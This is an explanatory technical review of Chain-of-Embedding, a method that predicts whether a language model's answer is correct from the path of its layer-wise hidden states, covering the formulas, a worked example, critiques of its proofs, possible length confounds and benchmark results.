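# Chain-of-Embedding: predicting whether a language model's answer is correct from its hidden states across layers

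## What Chain-of-Embedding measures and how the scores are computed

Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) estimates whether a large language model has answered a question correctly. It computes a single score for each answer from the vectors the model produces internally while writing that answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

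Suppose a company runs a model that answers thousands of questions a day. Some of the answers are wrong, but checking them all would cost too much. The company wants to score each answer so that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It could then have a person check the lowest-scoring answers, or withhold them. Wang and colleagues consider a similar case, in which many questions have been collected from the web but there is neither the time nor the staff to write reference answers.

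### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes an answer one token at a time. For each token it looks up a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as a sum:

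$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \Delta_l^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_l^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so it has 33 hidden states for every token, counting the looked-up vector as layer 0.

The model computes its output directly from only the last hidden state, which it multiplies by a matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick its next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Most earlier confidence scores start from these probabilities, while CoE uses the hidden states from every layer.

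### How to tell whether a score works

To test a score, researchers use questions whose right answers they know and compute the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one gives 100%. A value well below 50% means that the score tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

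FPR95 is the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones, so lower is better. It is closer than AUROC to what a user of the score would experience. With only three correct answers, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must drop to 0.4. The wrong answer at 0.5 passes and the one at 0.2 does not, so FPR95 is 50%. A score can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95, because a few correct answers with very low scores are enough to lower the threshold.

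### What was available in 2024

*Confidence over Time* (2026) groups confidence estimation methods into four families: logit-based, verbalized, consistency-based and internal-state-based. All four existed when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper.

Logit-based confidence scores use the model's output probabilities. The simplest score averages the probability of the most likely token at each position over the answer. The version of perplexity that Wang and colleagues use for comparison averages the negative logarithm of the same probability. The usual definition also takes an exponential, which does not change the ranking. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary at each position. These scores are easy to compute, but they measure certainty about wording, so they can indicate high confidence in a long solution even when one wrong step ruins it.

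*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure for verbalized confidence, which is to prompt the model for both an answer and a confidence level. In a variant called P(True), the model is given the question and its own proposed answer, and chooses between "True" and "False". The score is the probability it assigns to "True". Models tend to rate their own answers too highly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier studies, that the result also depends on the wording of the request.

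Consistency-based methods have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. This takes a lot of computation. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports that these methods typically need 10 to 20 answers per question.

The remaining family of methods uses the model's internal states, which in 2024 mostly meant training a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) describes two standard designs: a linear classifier on the final token's hidden state, and SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), a small neural network that can learn more complicated boundaries. A probe takes little compute to run, but training it requires answers labeled right or wrong, and a probe trained on one kind of question may fail on another.

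Wang and colleagues wanted to use hidden states without labels. EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, already did this by measuring how much hidden states from a middle layer vary across several sampled answers, but sampling those answers takes extra computation. Little earlier work had explored a score that uses hidden states, needs no labels, and works from a single answer.

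### The earlier work on trajectories

The first author, Yiming Wang, had already studied the path of hidden states across layers as a way to recognise maths problems unlike those in a model's training data. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on simple arithmetic word problems, then gave it new problems of the same kind and ten other sets of maths problems. At each layer they averaged the hidden states over the output tokens and measured how far this average moved from one layer to the next. After about layer 20, the movement became small within a few layers on familiar problems but stayed large on unfamiliar ones, a pattern they called "early stabilization".

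Their detector, the TV Score, compares a new path with the paths of familiar problems. At each layer, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the familiar examples and measures how far the new state lies from it. The score is the average change in that distance from layer to layer. On Llama 2 7B, it reached an average AUROC of 98.8% for problems far from the training set and 92.6% for closer ones, compared with 85.6% and 60.3% for the best competing methods. It predicted whether an answer was right much less well, with rank correlations of about 0.12 to 0.16.

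Like the earlier paper, CoE uses the path of hidden states across layers, but it doesn't use reference examples. It also interprets movement differently. In the earlier paper, large movement in the late layers was a sign that the model had not learned to handle a problem, whereas in CoE more movement counts in favour of an answer. These findings need not contradict each other, since CoE measures movement over all layers and relative to the distance between the endpoints, but they are reason to doubt that more movement generally means better thinking.

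### From hidden states to two features

The computation begins after the model has generated an answer of $T$ tokens. Write $z_l^t$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$. For each layer, CoE averages over the tokens of the answer:

$$h_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_l^t, \qquad l = 0, 1, \dots, L$$

The average excludes the question's tokens, although they influence it through attention. The result is a sequence of $L+1$ vectors, $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$. Wang and colleagues call this layer path the Chain-of-Embedding. The path has the same number of points whether the answer has twenty tokens or two thousand, which makes answers of different lengths easy to compare. However, one bad step among hundreds of sound ones in a long answer barely changes the average.

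Next come the distance and the angle between each pair of adjacent layers:

$$M_l = \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert_2, \qquad A_l = \arccos\left(\frac{h_{l+1}\cdot h_l}{\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert_2\,\lVert h_l\rVert_2}\right)$$

Each layer adds an update to every token's hidden state, and $M_l$ is the length of the average of these updates. If the updates for different tokens point in opposite directions, they cancel. $A_l$ is the angle in radians between two states as seen from the origin, not the angle by which the path bends. A straight path can therefore have large angles if it passes near the origin.

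Raw distances would favour answers whose first and last states happen to lie far apart, so the authors divide by the direct distance $M_{\text{tot}} = \lVert h_L - h_0\rVert_2$, and the angles by the direct angle $A_{\text{tot}}$ between $h_0$ and $h_L$. Averaging over the $L$ steps gives the magnitude feature and the angle feature:

$$\text{Mag} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\frac{M_l}{M_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \text{Ang} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\frac{A_l}{A_{\text{tot}}}$$

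The magnitude feature measures how indirect the path is. The path is at least as long as the straight line between its endpoints, so the feature is at least $1/L$, and it equals $1/L$ only when the states lie in order on that line. The angle feature has the same lower limit because the angles between successive states add up to at least the angle between the first and last states. Since this limit depends on the number of layers, values from models of different depths are not comparable.

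### Two ways to combine them

Wang and colleagues observed that correct answers tend to have a larger magnitude feature and a smaller angle feature than wrong ones. CoE-R, where R stands for real numbers, subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M_{\text{tot}}} - \frac{A_l}{A_{\text{tot}}}\right) = \text{Mag} - \text{Ang}$$

The authors' worry about this formula is that an abnormally large value of one feature can swamp the other. CoE-C, with C for complex numbers, is their remedy. A complex number is a point in a plane, which one can describe by its distance from the origin and its direction. CoE-C turns each layer step into an arrow with length $M_l$ and direction $A_l$, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the average:

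$$\text{CoE-C} = \left|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\,e^{iA_l}\right| = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\left(\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\cos A_l\right)^2 + \left(\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\sin A_l\right)^2}$$

This is Equation 7 in the main text, and it uses the raw distances. Algorithm 2 in the appendix, which is for the same score, first divides every $M_l$ by $M_{\text{tot}}$. Neither version scales the angles. The two results differ only by the factor $M_{\text{tot}}$, which varies between answers, so the two versions can rank answers differently. For CoE-R, the equation and the algorithm agree.

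*Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates CoE-C with raw distances and builds the complex number as $M_l + iA_l$. This makes the angle the imaginary part of the number instead of its direction, so a larger angle can only raise the score, whereas in CoE-R a larger angle lowers it. CoE-C figures from different papers may therefore come from different formulas, and anyone comparing them needs to check which one was used.

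### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic, although real hidden states have thousands. In a model with two layers, the path has three points. Consider two possible paths from (1, 0) to (1, 3), one that detours through (2, 2) and one that goes straight through (1, 1.5).

For the detour, the first step has length $\sqrt{1^2+2^2} \approx 2.236$ and the second has length $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.414$. The direct distance from start to end is 3, so the magnitude feature is $(2.236 + 1.414)/(2 \times 3) \approx 0.608$.

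The three points lie at angles of 0, 0.785 and 1.249 radians around the origin. The angles between adjacent points are 0.785 and 0.464, and the angle between the first and last points is 1.249, so the angle feature is $(0.785 + 0.464)/(2 \times 1.249) = 0.5$. CoE-R is $0.608 - 0.5 = 0.108$.

For the scaled CoE-C of Algorithm 2, the two arrows have lengths $2.236/3 \approx 0.745$ and $1.414/3 \approx 0.471$. Their average horizontal part is $(0.745\cos 0.785 + 0.471\cos 0.464)/2 \approx 0.474$, and their average vertical part is $(0.745\sin 0.785 + 0.471\sin 0.464)/2 \approx 0.369$. The length of the average arrow is $\sqrt{0.474^2 + 0.369^2} \approx 0.601$.

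The same steps for the straight path give the right-hand column.

| Quantity | Detour | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between adjacent states | 2.236 and 1.414 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Distance from first to last | 3 | 3 |
| Angles between adjacent states | 0.785 and 0.464 | 0.983 and 0.266 |
| Angle from first to last | 1.249 | 1.249 |
| Magnitude feature | 0.608 | 0.5 |
| Angle feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
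| **CoE-R** | **0.108** | **0** |
| Average horizontal part, scaled | 0.474 | 0.380 |
| Average vertical part, scaled | 0.369 | 0.274 |
| **CoE-C, scaled (Algorithm 2)** | **0.601** | **0.468** |
| CoE-C, unscaled (Equation 7) | 1.803 | 1.405 |

Both scores rank the detour higher. The angle feature is 0.5 for both paths because the states turn steadily in one direction, so the angles between successive states add up exactly to the angle between the first and last. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the states can also turn sideways, and the angles between successive states then add up to more. CoE-R separates these two paths by length alone. CoE-C separates them partly by length and partly because the straight path's two arrows point in more different directions, so they cancel each other a little more when averaged.

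Under Equation 7, an answer can score higher just because its hidden states are larger. In the example, doubling every coordinate of the straight path gives (2, 0), (2, 3) and (2, 6). The shape and angles stay the same, so CoE-R is still 0 and the scaled CoE-C from Algorithm 2 is still 0.468, below the detour's 0.601. But the unscaled CoE-C from Equation 7 doubles to about 2.809, above the detour's 1.803.

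### What "output-free" and "label-free" mean

Wang and colleagues call CoE output-free because its formulas take neither the answer's text nor the output probabilities as input. The model must still generate the whole answer first, because CoE averages hidden states over the answer's tokens, so it cannot warn in advance that a question is too hard. The score also depends on the text, because every scaled distance in the formulas depends on $h_0$, the average of the vectors looked up for the answer's tokens at layer 0.

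Computing the score adds very little time after generation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama 3 8B took about 12.6 seconds on average to produce an answer, and computing the score took about 1.1 milliseconds, not counting the work of obtaining the hidden states. Xing and colleagues object that storing all the hidden states uses a great deal of memory. This is true of software that keeps every token's states until the end, but CoE needs only their average at each layer, so software could instead keep a running total for each layer and update it after each token. CoE does require access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

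CoE is called label-free because it computes a score without correct answers, a trained classifier or an outside tool. Its design did depend on labels, because the signs in the formula reflect whether each feature tended to be higher for right or wrong answers from one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on four datasets. A user who applies CoE to a new model assumes that the same pattern holds there, and needs some labelled answers to check this.

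A user still needs labels to decide how high a score must be for an answer to count as correct. The paper's formal statement of the task includes a threshold for this, but CoE does not supply one, and the score is not a probability. Without labels, a company can still send the lowest-scoring tenth of its answers to a reviewer, but it cannot tell how many of the rest are wrong.

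## Whether the mathematical arguments for the scores hold

Wang and colleagues motivate CoE with an analogy to human thinking. They argue that CoE-C, like CoE-R, rises with the distances and falls with the angles, and that it is less sensitive to outliers than CoE-R.

### The analogy with fast and slow thinking

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Wang and colleagues argue that people who answer correctly tend to think more deliberately than people who answer wrongly, who tend to take a quicker, more direct route. They also cite research showing that a model's lower layers encode word forms and grammar and its higher layers encode meaning. They therefore treat the path of hidden states across layers as a kind of thinking path and suppose that it differs between correct and wrong answers.

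The analogy to human deliberation is a reasonable source of a hypothesis, but it isn't evidence. A person who deliberates takes more time, but a language model of the kind tested passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is, and can spend more time only by writing more tokens. Applied to tokens, the analogy would imply that longer answers are right more often, when they are usually wrong more often.

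The analogy doesn't explain the minus sign in CoE-R either. A more winding path should cover more distance and also turn through more angle, but Chain-of-Embedding reports that correct answers had a larger magnitude feature and a smaller angle feature. It calls the paths of correct answers "more convoluted" based on the first feature and those of wrong answers "more unstable" based on the second. The analogy would have fitted at least as well if both features had been larger for correct answers, so the only support for the minus sign is the measurements from Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

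Those measurements also separate correct from wrong answers less cleanly than the paper suggests. The paper describes the two features' distributions for correct and wrong answers as not overlapping, which is hard to reconcile with the AUROCs on the same model's answers to knowledge questions: 61% for the magnitude feature alone, 62% for the angle feature alone and 63% for CoE-R.

### Both features measure winding

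Multiplying the magnitude feature by the number of layers gives the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends:

$$L \cdot \text{Mag} = \frac{\sum_l M_l}{M_{\text{tot}}} = \frac{\text{path length}}{\text{straight-line distance}}$$

The angle feature has the same form. If we scale every state to length 1, the states lie on a sphere, and the angle between two states is the shortest distance between them along its surface. $L \cdot \text{Ang}$ is then the length of the path on the sphere divided by the length of the shortest route between its ends. CoE-R is therefore the difference between two measures of winding, divided by $L$. The paper does not state this, but it follows from the formulas.

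If the states lie in order along a straight path that does not pass through the origin, both ratios are 1 and CoE-R is 0. But a score of 0 does not mean the path is straight. The constructed example below compares three two-step paths from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0).

| Middle state | Winding in space | Winding on the sphere | CoE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0), on the straight line | 1 | 1 | 0 |
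| (2, 2, 0), farther from the origin | 3.162 | 1 | 1.081 |
| (0, 0, 1), off to the side | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The path through (0, 0, 1) is twice as long as the straight one and gets the same score. A detour that moves away from the origin and back raises CoE-R, but the angle term can cancel the increase from a sideways detour. CoE-R therefore does not measure how winding a path is, which is what the analogy was about.

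A simpler explanation for the findings is that the middle layers' average states are longer vectors when the answer is correct. Moving those states away from the origin can both lengthen the path and shrink the angles. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger angles of wrong answers to middle states that lie closer to the origin, based on a two-dimensional plot made with principal component analysis. That method normally subtracts the mean of the data first. If they did this, the plot's origin is not the one from which CoE measures its angles, so the plot can't show whether the explanation is correct.

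How much a path winds does not always distinguish correct reasoning from wrong reasoning. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) examined COCONUT, a method in which a model reasons in vectors instead of words. The paper compared the straight-line distance with the path length from one thought to the next and found no substantial difference between correct and wrong chains. These paths run across reasoning steps rather than layers, so the result does not contradict CoE, but it is evidence against a general rule that correct reasoning winds more.

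### Whether CoE-C falls as the angles grow

With the angle between the first and last states held fixed, CoE-R falls whenever any step's angle grows. Wang and colleagues argue that CoE-C nearly always does the same. Their Equation 9 expands the length of the average arrow. In terms of the step lengths $M_l$ and angles $A_l$, it reads:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\sum_l M_l^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} M_k M_l \cos(A_k - A_l)}$$

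CoE-C depends on the angles only through their differences, so adding the same amount to every angle leaves it unchanged, though the paper does not say this. All the arrows rotate together, so their average rotates too and keeps its length.

This is enough to rule out a score that falls with every angle. Add a small amount $c$ to all the angles. The score stays the same, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero, and by the chain rule that derivative is the sum of the partial derivatives:

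$$\sum_l \frac{\partial\,\text{CoE-C}}{\partial A_l} = 0$$

If increasing one angle lowers the score, increasing some other angle must raise it. Differentiating, again a step beyond the paper, shows which. If $\varphi$ is the direction of the average arrow, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CoE-C}}{\partial A_l} = -\frac{M_l}{L}\sin(A_l - \varphi)$$

Increasing a step's angle lowers the score if that angle is already above $\varphi$ and raises it if the angle is below.

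The detour in the earlier worked example had arrows at 0.785 and 0.464 radians and a scaled CoE-C of 0.601. With the lengths held fixed, adding 0.2 to both angles leaves the score at 0.601. Adding 0.2 only to the larger angle lowers it to 0.589, because the arrows spread apart. Adding 0.2 only to the smaller angle raises it to 0.607.

The argument in Chain-of-Embedding assumes that one step's angle jumps while the others stay the same, and that the jump is large compared with the differences between the steps. CoE-C does fall under that assumption, but this shows only that it falls when one step's angle moves away from the others. Chain-of-Embedding reports that wrong answers have a larger angle feature, which is an average over all the steps. If a wrong answer's angles are all larger by about the same amount, CoE-C cannot detect the increase.

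The argument about distances is sound. Chain-of-Embedding reports that more than 98% of the angles lie between 0 and $\pi/2$. When all of a path's angles lie in that range, no two arrows point in opposing directions, so lengthening any arrow lengthens the average.

The range of the angles limits how much they can affect CoE-C. If they all lie within a range of width $w$, smaller than $\pi$, each arrow extends at least $M_l\cos(w/2)$ along the middle direction of that range. CoE-C is then at least $\cos(w/2)$ times the average step length, and it can never exceed that average. For a range of half a radian, about 29 degrees, the lower limit is 97% of the average. With angles that similar, the scaled CoE-C is almost the same as the magnitude feature.

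Chain-of-Embedding reports a comparison that fits this. On Llama 3 8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, the AUROCs of CoE-C and the magnitude feature differed by at most 2.4 percentage points in all four subject areas. On Llama 2 7B, however, the gap on reading comprehension was almost 9 points.

### Whether CoE-C is more robust

Wang and colleagues worry that a wrong answer with one abnormally long step could pass for a correct one. They prove that lengthening a step by $\Delta$ raises CoE-C by no more than it raises CoE-R. Their proof takes several lines of algebra, but the triangle inequality gives the result at once. Lengthening an arrow by $\Delta$ adds a vector of length $\Delta$ to the sum of the arrows, so the length of the sum grows by at most $\Delta$. Dividing by $L$ gives

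$$\Delta\,\text{CoE-C} \le \frac{\Delta}{L} = \Delta\,\text{CoE-R}$$

The comparison between CoE-R and CoE-C assumes that both scores use the same step lengths and that the direct distance between the first and last states is fixed. It therefore applies to the scaled CoE-C of Algorithm 2. Under Equation 7, the same step can raise CoE-C by more than CoE-R when this distance is greater than one.

Even where the inequality holds, it does not show that CoE-C ranks answers better. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.30, a wrong one scores 0.20, and an abnormal step adds 0.15 to the wrong one. The wrong answer now scores 0.35 and ranks first. Halving all the scores reduces the increment to 0.075, but the wrong answer still ranks first, by 0.175 to 0.15. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change. Yet by the paper's criterion, half of CoE-R would be more robust than CoE-R.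 The ranking depends on how large the increment is relative to the gap between correct and wrong answers, and the proof does not address that gap.

The reduction may also be small. If the abnormal step's angle is within half a radian of the average arrow's direction, CoE-C increases by at least 88% of the amount that CoE-R does.

A better argument for CoE-C, which the paper does not make, is that it never divides by an angle. CoE-R divides by $A_{\text{tot}}$, which is close to zero when the first and last states point in nearly the same direction, so its angle feature can become very large. This may be part of why CoE-C gave steadier results than CoE-R on Qwen1.5-7B.

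### What averaging over tokens hides

Both scores start from averages over the answer's tokens, so one wrong digit in the last line of a long answer barely affects them. An earlier mistake could affect them more, because attention carries information from it into later tokens. Averaging also discards token order, so the scores cannot be used to find where in the answer something changed.

Reducing the path to distances and angles loses more. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) points out that single-number descriptions of a path discard the direction of each update. Its method keeps the full update vector for every token and layer and trains a classifier on the sequence, so it needs labels. According to *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026), the full vectors predicted valid reasoning better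 than single-number descriptions did.

### How answer length could affect the scores

The layer path has the same number of points for every answer, but its shape may still depend on answer length. In a simplified model (not from the paper), each layer's update to a token has a part common to all tokens and a random part that differs from token to token. Averaging over an answer's $T$ tokens keeps the common part, while the mean squared length of the random part falls in proportion to $1/T$.

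Suppose ten layers have common parts that all have length 1 and point the same way, plus independent random parts with mean squared length 100. For an answer of 20 tokens, a typical step of the averaged path has length $\sqrt{1 + 100/20} \approx 2.45$, and the direct distance is about $\sqrt{100 + 1000/20} \approx 12.2$, so the whole path is about 2.0 times as long as the direct distance. For an answer of 500 tokens, the ratio is about 1.08. The longer answer looks much straighter, although the quality of the reasoning is the same.

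Hidden states in a real model are not independent from token to token, so the effect could be weaker or reversed there. If it is not reversed, the magnitude feature would favour short answers, which are more often right. Su, Healey and colleagues found in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) that wrong answers to the competition problems in the MATH dataset averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged fewer than 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the same tendency in nearly all the models it covers. The tendency holds well below the maximum length, so answers cut off at the limit are not the only cause.

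Length can distort an AUROC in another way, through the grading. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, consider graders that make mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, they pull every AUROC towards 50% by the same factor. Their formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (p + q - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

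where $p$ is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $q$ is the corresponding share for answers marked wrong. If both are 90%, a true AUROC of 75% comes out as 70%, and the ranking of different scores stays the same.

The ranking can change when the grader and the score share a bias. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects some long answers, and a confidence score gives long answers low values. The score then appears to detect errors that are really the grader's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores with seven grading methods on one-sentence answers. When the grader measured word overlap or similarity to a reference answer, counting the answer's tokens or characters did about as well as established scores. When a language model did the grading, which agreed better with human judges, those counts ranked last. CoE was not among the eight scores.

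Wang and colleagues graded by exact match, which should largely remove this bias because the length of the working does not affect whether the final answer matches. But wrong answers can still be longer than correct ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, also graded by exact match, and length alone still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 96.5% on one benchmark. The strongest result came from a model without reasoning training, so the problem is not limited to reasoning models.

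The original experiments also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 6.5% of Llama 3 8B's MATH answers. Those answers are the longest in the set, and most probably count as wrong because they stop before giving a result.

If CoE does partly measure length, its AUROC still accurately describes how well it ranks those answers. But a user could get that part of the benefit by counting tokens, without access to the hidden states. Comparing correct and wrong answers of similar length would show how much CoE adds beyond length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports length-controlled results of this general kind for its own label-free score.

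Gjølbye and colleagues found that correcting for answer length can reverse a correlation. They studied paths that run from token to token at a single layer, which become less direct as a longer answer adds more points. On programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. CoE's paths do not gain points as answers get longer, so these figures do not apply to it. The effect of length on CoE's results remains unknown, because no published study appears to have tested it with answer length held fixed.

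## The authors' experiments against logit-based and verbalized confidence

The mathematical arguments don't show how well CoE ranks real answers, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. Wang and colleagues tested it on seven open models from 2023 and 2024. Five have 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral 7B), and two are about ten times larger (Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B).

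### The questions and the competing scores

The questions come from six datasets in four domains:

- Mathematics: GSM8K and the harder MATH.
- Reasoning: CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and TheoremQA, which has 800 university-level problems in mathematics, engineering, physics and finance.
- Knowledge: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.
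- Understanding: the English part of Belebele, which has 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages.

The authors prompted each model to reason step by step before giving its final answer. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and graded the answers by exact match.

CoE had ten label-free competitors. Five of them use the logits of a single answer. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives to vocabulary entry $v$ at position $t$, the three scores described earlier are:

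$$\text{maximum probability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max_v p_t(v)$$

$$\text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t -\log \max_v p_t(v)$$

$$\text{entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v -p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Temperature scaling divides the logits by 0.7 and then computes the maximum probability as before. These four scores measure nearly the same thing, and their average AUROCs on mathematics are all between 64.9% and 66.1%. The fifth, energy, depends on the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, and it reached only 52.8%.

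Four other competing methods need five outputs per question. One adds random characters such as spaces to the question and measures how much the resulting answers overlap in wording. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the maximum probability varies. Length-normalized entropy averages the entropy over several sampled answers. The fourth is EigenScore, the earlier hidden-state method.

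The remaining competing method, labelled "verbal confidence" in the results, is P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True", and not a confidence figure that the model states. The prompt lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and ends with "The proposed answer is:". A chat model might well continue with "(A)" instead of "True", and the probability of "True" would then be a poor measure of its judgement. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, avoids part of this problem by asking directly for "True" or "False", adding up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, and comparing the two totals.

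The main comparison omits two simple baselines, answer length and the share of sampled answers that reach the same final result. That share can be high even when the solutions differ in wording.

### Average results and exceptions

The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models, in percent.

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Entropy | P(True) | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 69.4 | 75.2 | 66.1 | 52.3 | Entropy, 66.1 |
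| Reasoning | 63.2 | 63.5 | 55.2 | 46.6 | Entropy, 55.2 |
| Knowledge | 63.7 | 63.9 | 54.9 | 47.6 | Overlap in wording, 56.1 |
| Understanding | 66.5 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | EigenScore, 59.3 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 8.3 percentage points over the best competitor. That figure is slightly too high because it uses the better of the two CoE scores in each domain, which a user without labels could not identify. It also uses the 9.8-point lead over the wording-overlap method in mathematics, where entropy is the stronger competitor and the lead is 9.1 points. Using CoE-C in every domain gives an average gain of 7.7 points. This is still a clear lead, especially since the comparison picks the best of ten competitors separately in each domain.

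CoE-C had a higher AUROC than all ten competing methods in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and domain. Its AUROC was particularly high on mathematics with the two large models, at 79.4% for Llama 3 70B and 84.3% for Qwen2-72B. On the reasoning questions, its AUROC did not rise consistently with model size.

The worst exception was CoE-R on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B. Its AUROC was 38.4%, so it ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. On the same answers, CoE-C reached 77.2% and the magnitude feature alone reached 74.9%. Subtracting the angle feature therefore made a useful score misleading, and someone using CoE-R without labels could not have noticed.

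Entropy had the highest AUROC on understanding with Qwen2-72B, at 77.6% against 75.5% for CoE-R and 74.9% for CoE-C. This gap could be due to chance, because an AUROC in this range has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points if a strong model gets about 60 of Belebele's 900 questions wrong. The wording-overlap method also beat both CoE scores twice, on mathematics with Mistral 7B (75.7% against 72.2% for CoE-C) and on understanding with Qwen1.5-7B (57.1% against 55.1%).

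P(True)'s AUROC fell below 50% in several cases, and as low as 38.8% on reasoning with Llama 3 70B. The authors attribute this mainly to overconfidence. But overconfidence alone does not lower an AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The scores must also have failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the prompt's wording may be partly why.

### How many wrong answers get through

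At a threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers, CoE-C accepts an average of 73% of wrong answers on mathematics, 88% on reasoning, 85% on knowledge and 84% on understanding.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths problems, 700 correctly and 300 incorrectly. At its average rate for mathematics, CoE-C would accept 665 right answers and 218 wrong ones, so about 75% of the accepted answers would be correct, up from 70%. It would send the other 117 to a reviewer, who would find 82 errors among them. With the same mix of right and wrong answers on the reasoning questions, CoE-C would flag only 36 errors, along with 35 correct answers. Entropy would catch fewer errors at the same setting, 61 on mathematics and 21 on reasoning.

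The acceptance rates are further evidence against the authors' statement that the feature distributions do not overlap. They based that statement on plots for Qwen2-7B, but on this model CoE-C accepted 92% of the wrong answers to the knowledge questions and 81% of the wrong answers to the understanding questions. The plots may show mainly the densest part of each distribution, and those parts can be separate even when the full distributions overlap heavily.

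### What each feature contributes

Wang and colleagues also tested the magnitude and angle features separately on four of the smaller models. In 14 of 16 cases, at least one of the combined scores beat both single features.

Combining the features brought only small gains, however. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B, the better combined score beat the better single feature by an average of 0.7 points and by at most 2.2 points. On mathematics with Llama 3 8B, the magnitude feature alone reached 74.5% and beat both combinations.

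The better single feature depends on the domain. For Llama 3 8B, the angle feature scored much higher than the magnitude feature on reasoning (62.7% against 55.6%) and understanding (64.3% against 56.9%). CoE-R kept this advantage, while CoE-C stayed close to the magnitude feature and scored only 55.9% on reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that CoE-C can be nearly insensitive to the angles. Neither combination is safer everywhere, because CoE-R failed badly on another model and CoE-C made little use of the angles on this one.

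### Harder questions and other languages

CoE's lead was small on the easier datasets, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and much larger on MATH and TheoremQA. The authors suggest that harder problems produce more complex thinking paths, which give CoE more information to use.

For Llama 3 8B, the signal seems to be weak on easy questions. The model's mathematics result is the plain average of GSM8K and MATH. If its reasoning result is also a plain average, of TheoremQA and CommonsenseQA, then CoE-C, which scores 60.5% on TheoremQA, would have an AUROC of only about 51% on CommonsenseQA, barely better than guessing. CoE-R would be at about 58%.

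The larger lead on hard datasets may have other causes. Solutions to hard problems may vary more in length, and length may affect the scores. MATH also mixes problems of very different difficulty, so a score that only tracked difficulty would rank answers fairly well there, even if it could not separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

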